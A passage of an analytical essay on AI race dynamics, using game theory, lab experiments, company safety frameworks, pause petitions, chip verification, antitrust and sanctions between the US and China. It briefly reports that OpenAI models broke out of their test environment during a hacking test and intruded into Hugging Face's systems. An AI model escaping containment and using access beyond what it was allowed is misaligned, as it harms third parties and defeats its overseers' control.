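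Selection of this kind can be slow. If careful companies grow by 20% a year and careless ones by 30%, and each kind starts with half the market, the careless ones will have 60% after five years and 69% after ten. If the important decisions about AI come within a few years, growth alone won't remove the careful companies before then. Investors can act much faster. A company that needs billions of dollars a year for chips can fail within months if investors think it has fallen behind.

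Company law adds less pressure to pursue profit than people often suppose. American directors owe duties to shareholders, and in 2010 a Delaware court told the directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, that they couldn't justify a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, by putting the company's community-minded culture ahead of shareholders' financial interests. But courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions. If shareholders sued a board for delaying a dangerous model, the board could argue that an accident would ruin the company, and would probably win. Shareholders would find it easier to replace the directors.

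Elections can likewise stop leaders from making agreements they would otherwise want. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a hawk, who can credibly threaten to walk away from an international deal, and a dove, who can't. The hawk therefore has more leverage to renegotiate after an election. If voters choose the candidate who will do better for them in future, a hawk may reject an immediate deal that would benefit both countries. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2016) finds that the threat of losing office can strengthen negotiations in some conditions and make them fail in others, so elections don't always make leaders more selfish.

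Leaders may also misjudge what voters want. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official who gave up on an AI agreement because they expected voters to hate it could be making the same mistake, and would look selfish or nationalistic to people abroad.

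Some companies have tried to protect themselves from these pressures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Such charters give directors who want to be careful a legal reason for caution, but don't force other directors to be careful. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so the public can't. A charter also doesn't stop directors who fear a more dangerous rival from racing.

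Employees can restrain a company too, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs. Google let a military AI contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. But employees can also work against restraint. When the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Many of them owned a stake in the company, and loyalty to colleagues probably mattered as well. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't keep him out when the staff opposed the decision.

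The argument from selection is therefore strong over the long run and for companies that depend on impatient investors, but much weaker as a claim that today's leaders have no choice. Leaders can act on their own preferences, generous or not, if their company has a comfortable lead, if they are founders who control most of the votes, or if their government isn't facing an election.

### Which findings carry over

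| Finding about individuals | Does it hold for organisations? |
|---|---|
| People respond to cooperation with cooperation | Probably. Executives repaid trust, and groups competed less against a rival that reciprocated. |
| People cooperate when they expect to meet again | Yes, in the laboratory. Teams learned to do it better than individuals. |
| People give up money for a stranger they meet once | Less often when a group decides. Executives and politicians did so as individuals, but researchers haven't tested them with shareholders' or taxpayers' money. |
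| Talking increases cooperation | Yes inside a group, but less between groups. |
| Punishing free riders helps the group | It can reverse. In a contest, it makes both groups fight harder and leaves them poorer. |
| People overspend to win a prize | Yes, and groups overspend more. |

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who decide for an organisation while competing with another one. Groups of students can represent the deciding and executives the competing, but their results differ, and nobody knows which would prevail in a real boardroom. Researchers could help fill this gap by offering executives a prize for their actual company, letting them cut safety at outsiders' expense, and requiring them to explain the decision to their board.

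## How have AI companies and governments acted so far?

Nobody has run an experiment in which executives race on behalf of their own companies, but the companies have made public promises and then had to decide whether to keep them. So have the governments of the United States and China. A company or government could be self-regarding, conditionally cooperative or distrustful. It could also be cooperative in words only, which means that it endorses restraint without changing what it spends or releases, and weakens a promise once the promise starts to hurt. These four descriptions lead to different predictions about what it will do:

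| | Rivals are visibly careful | Nobody can tell what rivals are doing | A proposed rule would cost the actor its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | Matches them only if that pays | Cuts safety unless caution pays | Opposes the rule |
| Conditionally cooperative | Matches them | Acts on its best guess | Accepts the rule if it binds everyone |
| Distrustful | Matches them once it has proof | Assumes the worst and cuts safety | Accepts the rule if inspectors can check everyone |
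| Cooperative in words only | Praises them and carries on | Promises care and carries on | Welcomes the idea and resists the details |

More than one description can fit the same company. A company can be distrustful whether it is selfish or generous, and a selfish company will often cooperate in words only, because talk requires little sacrifice.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards required for each. These frameworks are a little like the contribution tables that students filled in at Zurich, because a company says in advance how it will respond to what others do.

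OpenAI may relax the requirements in its Preparedness Framework if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

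If OpenAI kept to that last condition, it would always remain safer than a careless rival. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 3, and the same rule would not justify the rival going below 3. By contrast, most conditional cooperators in Zurich gave a little less than the others.

Whether OpenAI can meet the condition about overall risk depends on the type of danger. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, weaker safeguards on a similar model may add little danger. But if the danger is that OpenAI's own system escapes control, a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's precautions any less useful, so the company should rarely be able to justify relaxing them.

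According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did, but Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026. One executive told *TIME*, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

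Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its promises about competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive price, or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research.

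| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, is containing the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
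| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The second promise is conditional cooperation, but on demanding terms. The Zurich students responded to the average of what the others gave, while Anthropic responds to the least careful competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release it from the promise. If Anthropic has four competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of safety, there is only a 41% chance that all four will.

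Anthropic explains the change by describing a world where it pauses, others carry on without strong safeguards and the least careful set the pace. It says this "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, which is how a distrustful company would behave. A company that was cooperative in words only might also have dropped the promise just before it began to restrict it. Less than nine months later, on November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this decision on what the company expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold.

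The filing brings the first promise in the table closer to being tested. A purely selfish company would have little reason to choose to give up a lead. But it could safely make this promise if it expected to always have a strong competitor. Anthropic can probably say truthfully that it has no clear evidence of being far ahead.

Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. Its Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 says that some precautions benefit society much less unless everyone takes them, and that whether the company takes them may depend on whether others take similar ones. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

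All three frameworks describe conditional cooperation. However, the experimenters in Zurich knew what the other players had given and made everyone follow their own table. An AI company decides for itself whether its rivals have met the condition, often with poor evidence, and can rewrite its framework. Even a selfish company could sign any of the three at little risk.

### The calls to slow down

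In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX, which teaches businesses about AI). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and Amodei.

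The petition asked for the ability to slow down later, without committing anyone to do so now. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to help the government and other companies develop the means. A company that was cooperative only in words could easily have said the same. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and distrusted its rivals would most need a way to verify that they were slowing down too, so it might also have started by helping to develop one.

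Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, safety standards and limits on speed agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei asked companies to give up the benefits of moving faster, but he argued that a coordinated slowdown would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

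According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis had also backed the call. Such support may reveal little, as Musk's record shows. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and registered a new AI company, xAI. Nobody paused, so he never had to show whether he supported the pause only in words or wanted one but expected others to ignore it.

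*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlines American legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and host outside evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development. Amodei still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

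*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry, or one company in it, gets the government to write rules that serve its own interests.

Rules can certainly favour the companies that ask for them. If outside testing costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $50 billion worth of AI a year and 10% for one that sells $500 million. Anthropic also already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would force its competitors to catch up. Another of its policies would protect its position more directly. When other companies signed a letter in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download, Anthropic didn't sign. As Willison notes, Amodei instead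 called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which rivals train their models on a stronger model's answers. (Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.)

Other parts of the plan support the charge less. Limits on automated research would mostly restrict the companies that have automated the most, and Anthropic has just said it crossed its own threshold. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A self-interested company in the lead could still favour a speed limit that preserved its lead, but it would gain more from a law that restricted only its competitors.

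Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the law might still be worth having. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a binding rule that made both developers keep up safety would raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3, so both would want the rule for entirely selfish reasons.

### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed down first, after several of its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. The models had broken out of their test environment during a test of their hacking skills. Tests then suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued.

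Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If so, a rival without the monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power.

In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, no company would pause as OpenAI did. The pause shows that a company can slow down for a while without an agreement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was generous. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so a selfish company might have paused too. The pause was also short. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra did have critical abilities and described stronger safeguards for its release.

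If the rivals of the company that paused had been conditional cooperators who saw the pause as a sacrifice, some of them should have slowed down in return. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, even though Amodei had said in September that every leading company should act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, although Hassabis had backed a slower pace. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

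Frequent releases are weak evidence of carelessness, since a company can test each small improvement thoroughly. Amodei's definition of pacing also allows training to continue, provided companies take enough time to make their models safe. But if the calls had made much difference by November, there should have been at least some delay, and outsiders could see very little delay.

On the day Amodei published the November plan, Anthropic stopped making new advanced models generally available so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September, and an October roadmap set a deadline of January 15, 2027, for its policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI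 Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The pause is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's cooperation goes beyond words, because a company that depends on selling access to its best models loses money by withholding them. But the pause came only three weeks after a major release, when the loss was probably smallest. It also applied to general release, and a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. That might even help it pull ahead, because rivals can't study or copy a model they can't use. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to avoid an accident.

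Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He also describes using other companies' self-interest to make them safer. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If that account is right, competition for researchers can improve safety even among companies that care only about themselves. It also means that copying another company's safeguard doesn't show that a company cares about safety.

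### The American and Chinese governments

The two governments have talked about AI safety several times since 2023. They have not agreed to limit how either country develops AI.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | Their officials held the first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, without a joint statement |
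| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | China signed the statement of the Paris AI summit and the United States refused |
| July 2025 | China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, three days after the United States published its plan to win the race |
| September 2026 | The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

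None of these steps required either side to give up much. Neither government had announced plans to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and China could propose a world organisation without changing its own research. Small steps are also a natural way to begin for two governments that distrust each other. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The US and Chinese governments have been much more active in trade. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules on December 2, 2024, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, which are also important for electronics. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend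 some of its newest restrictions for a year. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported.

The two governments answer each other's restrictions and concessions in kind, which is encouraging for any agreement that relies on a threat to stop cooperating. But so far they have been trading access to chips and metals. Neither has offered to slow its own AI development if the other does, so nobody knows how either would respond to such an offer. Their bargaining over trade also reveals little about whether they are selfish or distrustful, because both kinds of government would bargain in much the same way.

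Export controls also make American intentions harder for China to judge. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line" on chips. Even if American officials see the chip controls as a precaution that allows more time for safety, Chinese officials could reasonably see them as an attempt to win the AI race, and suspect that any proposal for a joint slowdown has the same purpose.

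President Trump's remarks on AI have been mixed. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, yet the hotline with China came out of a state visit he hosted that month. Amodei notes that the White House has published an accord on superintelligence that recommends steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

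A distrustful leader would state the condition about China, but so would one who simply wanted to win. The remarks shifted within weeks, so they probably reflect the audience and the politics of the moment more than a settled American policy. A Chinese planner would learn more from whether the hotline works and what happens to the chip rules.

### Why different motives look alike

Suppose a selfish company faces the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It cuts safety but asks for a law that binds everyone. A second company faces the stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and thinks there is only a 40% chance that its rival will be careful. Its average payoff is 1.2 if it keeps up safety and 1.4 if it cuts safety, so it cuts safety too, and it also wants the law. Both companies race while calling for regulation, which is roughly what outsiders saw in the autumn of 2026.

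If inspectors make each company 95% sure that its rival is being careful, the second company keeps up safety, because that is now worth 2.85 on average, compared with 1.95 for cutting it. The first company still cuts safety, because that is worth 4.8, compared with 2.85 for keeping it up. A company's behavior is therefore more revealing after it gets good evidence about its rivals than before.

This test can distinguish fear from the temptation to exploit a careful rival, but it can't distinguish a decent company from a selfish one in a stag hunt. That would require a case where a company would gain from cutting safety and nobody would find out.

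| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A company keeps cutting safety after inspectors confirm that its rivals are careful | It isn't cutting safety out of distrust |
| A company weakens a promise only after a rival has visibly cut safety | Conditional cooperation, and not just pessimism about rivals |
| A company supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals | It isn't trying to capture the regulator |
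| A company with a clear lead delays a profitable model | It isn't purely self-regarding, unless it fears an accident or a lawsuit |
| A company pays for precautions that protect outsiders and that nobody else would notice | Concern for others |

Embedded evaluators could make some of these observations, because they would see the precautions that a company takes in private. Before each major decision, they could also ask managers to write down what they expect rivals to do, much as Fischbacher and Gächter asked their students to guess what others would contribute. If a company cut safety while expecting its rivals to be careful, it could not claim that it did so because it distrusted them.

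Some evidence may come soon. If Anthropic resumes releases as soon as a competitor overtakes it, without better safeguards, its pause will look less like a change of priorities. OpenAI has said it will revise its Preparedness Framework, and the new version will show whether the company still promises to stay more careful than its least careful rival. The hotline between the two governments offers a small test. A purely self-interested government, or a very distrustful one, would be unlikely to report an embarrassing accident before the other side had heard of it, because the report would give a rival something to use against it.

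## Which cooperation mechanisms could work between AI companies and between states?

Companies and governments can cooperate without knowing their rivals' motives, because some arrangements make restraint worthwhile even for selfish or distrustful players. Experiments and models suggest six: repeated dealings, visible conduct, conditional commitments, sanctions by rivals, a central enforcer and a shared prize. Most of these suit a few companies under one legal system better than rival states, but competition law creates problems for companies that states don't have.

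### Repeated dealing

In experiments, selfish players cooperate if they are likely to meet again and can respond quickly to cheating. The leading AI companies come close to meeting these conditions. They release models every few months and hire each other's researchers, so a company that dropped its safety tests probably couldn't keep that secret for long. Cheating between states can be harder to detect, because a government can hide a military project for years.

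Slow detection makes cheating more tempting. In the safety game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the race lasts three years on average. If companies need three months to notice cheating and respond, they play 12 rounds on average, and cooperation can last as long as cheating has less than a 45% chance of winning the whole race at once. If governments need a year, they play three rounds on average, and the limit falls to 25%. The general limit is 1 − 1/(2δ), where δ is the chance of another round. If no lead can ever be decisive, cooperation can last in both cases.

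The danger is greatest near the end of the race. Tan finds that verifying research slows the race while the technology is under development, but makes the last stage unstable because one side may rush to finish first. Officials may also take larger risks by then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind a rival. Companies and governments therefore can't rely on repeated dealing alone, but they could use the early rounds to set up inspections or a shared prize, which depend less on what happens later.

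### Making conduct visible

Players can reciprocate each other's actions only if they can see them. But in the Armstrong model, knowing more about rivals often makes the race more dangerous, so whether transparency helps depends on what it reveals.

A leader in that model becomes more careful if it learns that it is well ahead, and less careful if it learns that its lead is small. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 when it leads by 0.4, and 0.1 when it leads by 0.05. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same two effects between states. In both models, though, players learn about each other's capability but choose their own safety levels without seeing how careful their rivals are being, so the results are a reason to be cautious about publishing capabilities but not a reason to hide safety work.

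It is hard for an AI company to show rivals that it is acting safely without also revealing its progress. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon measures both danger and skill, and a record of how a company used its chips shows how much it trained as well as how much it tested. Evaluators inside the companies could act as intermediaries, telling rivals only whether a company had met an agreed standard and giving the scores to a regulator.

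*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes how AI systems could read a company's code and report only violations, so that human inspectors never see its trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the right review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

Bad conduct can also spread when rivals can see it. In the laboratory AI race, people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Inspections will therefore help most if they begin when companies are already fairly careful.

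### What inspectors can and can't check

States need verification to see what other states are doing. Most proposals focus on computer chips, because advanced AI needs many of them and they are easier to track than ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Seven include inspections of data centres and six include satellite monitoring. Four set a strict limit on the computation used for a training run, but their limits differ by a factor of up to 1,000.

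Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks:

- stopping known data centres from breaking the rules
- making sure that all new chips go to known data centres
- finding hidden data centres.

They think existing proposals could together handle the known data centres, since inspectors could shut down a site if they were unsure what it was doing. Tracking new chips is also feasible because few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need.

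Hidden data centres are the weak point. A data centre's size is usually measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | It draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot |
| 1,000 | It can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
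| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container and needs no unusual cooling |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that 10,000 H100s isn't a firm detection limit, because the figure comes from a single analysis of public data and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government tried to hide a site, inspectors couldn't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Researchers can't account for roughly a million of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips.

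Inspection also gets harder over time. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to build an equally dangerous system, so an agreement that inspectors can check today may in a few years have to cover sites too small for them to find.

Limits on research are harder still to check. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody could find every group of eight chips in the world, so many of the 28 checks Scher lists focus on people instead. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and auditors who work full time inside companies. This is possible because, by Scher's estimate, only tens of thousands of people have the skills that matter. Monitoring people will help much less once AI systems do most of the research, and some of the 28 checks aren't ready for use.

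*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording all the data going in and out of a declared group of chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. This is progress on the easier part of the problem, but the method doesn't address chips that a government has failed to declare.

Companies under one legal system are much easier to inspect than rival states. A court can order a search, and the law can protect an employee who reports a hidden project. In a rival state, the same report might count as treason. Scher notes that the United States has had full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. International inspection is weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member country, but none ever has.

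According to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), even Amodei, who wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, concedes that a limit both sides could verify may not be achievable. A narrower agreement to verify what happens in the two countries' largest declared data centres looks more realistic. It would at least force anyone cheating to use smaller or well-hidden ones.

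### Conditional commitments

In experiments, conditional promises ("I will if you will") worked best when a computer enforced the condition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that even without a deal, one company can improve a race by convincingly committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly. Its competitors respond by slowing down too, which can leave all the companies better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, then removed the promise from its own policy. To convince its rivals, a company would have to give someone else the power to enforce its commitment.

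American companies also take a legal risk if they make such promises to each other. Each company can slow down on its own, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to offer customers less. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for AI services sued the four companies on September 18, 2026. The plaintiffs point out that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed the September essay by Anthropic's Amodei on the day it appeared. They claim that the endorsements were part of an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

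Good intentions aren't always a legal defence when competitors cooperate. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because doing so would lead to unsafe work. Courts have reason to be suspicious, since companies can also cooperate to delay safety measures. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

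AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debate whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. An agreement on how to test models is probably much easier to defend than one on when to release them. Amodei suggested that the government could mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid the antitrust problem altogether, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of coordinating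 with each other.

States don't face competition law, and they often make conditional commitments. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was to take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of those chemicals. This was a better condition than requiring every country to join because it was more likely to be met. If eight AI developers each have an independent 90% chance of signing an agreement, there is only a 43% chance that all eight sign, but a 96% chance that at least six do.

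The choice between these conditions depends on the danger. An agreement among six of eight developers is worth having if their care removes most of the risk, but the two outside can undo it if the risk comes from the least careful developer. Open models add to the problem because anyone can download one and build on it without repeating the most expensive work. Hsiao reports that on the weekend when the American companies called for a slowdown, Xi was promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI to developing countries. With such a network, the members of a pact would have to worry about developers in many more countries.

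### Sanctions by rivals

Fines between players sustain cooperation in some experiments and leave groups poorer in others, especially when the targets take revenge. Nobody has tested fines in a race between real developers. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added them to their earlier model. In the model, a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, but loses some of its own speed.

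Suppose that the race is short, that safe developers move at a speed of 1 and that unsafe ones move at 1.5. If a punishment costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from the target, and *a* is that amount, then punishers are more likely to replace unsafe developers than the reverse when the risk of a disaster is above about

1 − 1/(4.5 − 2*a*).

| Speed that each side loses | Risk above which punishers have the advantage |
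|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

In the model, a developer that gives up a speed of 1 to punish an unsafe competitor stops completely, but this still makes unsafe development less likely to spread. Developers copy whoever earns the most per round, and an unsafe developer that takes longer to win the prize earns less per round, so others are less likely to copy it. In ordinary cooperation games, punishment helps only if the target loses much more than the punisher. The result is less convincing for real companies, because few would abandon the race to delay a competitor, and a competitor with patient investors might not mind the delay.

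Han and colleagues also let safe developers speed each other up. If helping lowers the helper's speed by 1.5 and raises the other developer's by 3, helpers have the advantage over unsafe developers when the risk is above 44%. However, a safe developer that accepts help and never gives any does better than one that helps. Punishment can also do harm. Below a risk of 33%, the developers in this example would earn more if they were all unsafe, but punishment that slows its target a lot and the punisher only a little can still deter them from being unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unclear and penalties when it is clearly high.

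Like their earlier model, this one leaves out harm to outsiders. If we include that harm, slowing down at a 20% risk might be right, and a regulator who waited for better evidence would endanger other people's lives.

Companies have few legal ways to punish each other. They can publish a rival's failures, report the rival, or stop sharing research with it. If several companies agreed to cut off a supplier or competitor, they could face another competition lawsuit.

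States have more powerful sanctions, such as cutting off exports of chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both. This threat might get China to negotiate. But people in experiments trusted fines less when the punisher profited from them, and the United States would profit from weakening Chinese AI. China has also answered earlier American restrictions with its own. Sanctions would be easier to accept if both governments agreed beforehand what counts as a violation and how large the response can be.

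### A central enforcer

An institution that reliably punishes free riders can make even selfish players cooperate if its rules bind everyone and it can tell who has broken them. A government can do this for the companies under its laws by licensing developers, putting inspectors in their offices, fining them and stopping releases.

Courts can also help by holding developers liable. In Tan's model, a player ignores the size of a catastrophe because it would suffer the same loss if its rival deployed AI first. Under liability, only the developer responsible has to pay, so the size of the damages affects its decision. In the earlier example, deployment cost 8 and had an 80% chance of being safe, so a player deployed once AI was worth more than 10. If that player also had to pay 40 in damages after a failure, it would wait until AI was worth more than 20.

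Tan argues that liability would deter a reckless developer even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because the same flaw could instead cause a lesser disaster, and the developer can't know in advance which. This seems right for large companies with a lot to lose, but liability is a much weaker deterrent for a small company that any serious accident would bankrupt.

A government can also change the race itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms, regulating their resources or adding a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Dziuda told UChicago News that governments might limit the number of competitors and support the rest, so that they had the resources for both safety and progress. A public project that put safety first could encourage private rivals to be more careful. UChicago News reports that Switzerland is now working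 on something similar.

Consolidation would also give a few companies more power over customers, workers and perhaps the government that regulates them. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and an industry of two or three very large companies could do so more easily. Any mergers would need to be accompanied by a strong regulator.

No institution can enforce an agreement between the United States and China the way a government can between companies, and both countries can veto any action by the United Nations Security Council. The closest substitute is control over the supply of chips, because the few companies and countries that make them could agree to stop supplying a violator. But most of those countries are American allies, so China would have good reason to see this as enforcement by its rival. China could accept it more easily if Chinese inspectors also had access to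 American data centres and a joint body decided when to cut off supplies.

### Sharing the prize

All of these arrangements try to stop players from cheating, while sharing the prize gives them less reason to cheat. In contests, people overspend less when experimenters divide the prize than when one winner takes it all.

Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the Armstrong model. The winner gives a share τ (tau) of the prize to good causes, and *d* measures how bad a company finds this use of the money, from 0 for as good as winning itself to 1 for as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls from *e* to

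*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

If τ is 1, the companies have nothing left to fight over. Effective enmity is 0 and they all choose full safety.

A company will sign the clause if the extra safety is worth more to it than the money it gives up, so companies have the strongest reason to share when the race is most dangerous. Suppose everyone's capability will become public during the race. In a fairly mild race between two companies, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, each expects a payoff of about 0.58 without the clause. If it pledges everything, it expects 1 − *d*, so it should sign if *d* is below about 0.42. In a bitter race between five companies, with an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each expects only 0.03 without the clause and should sign if *d* is below 0.97.

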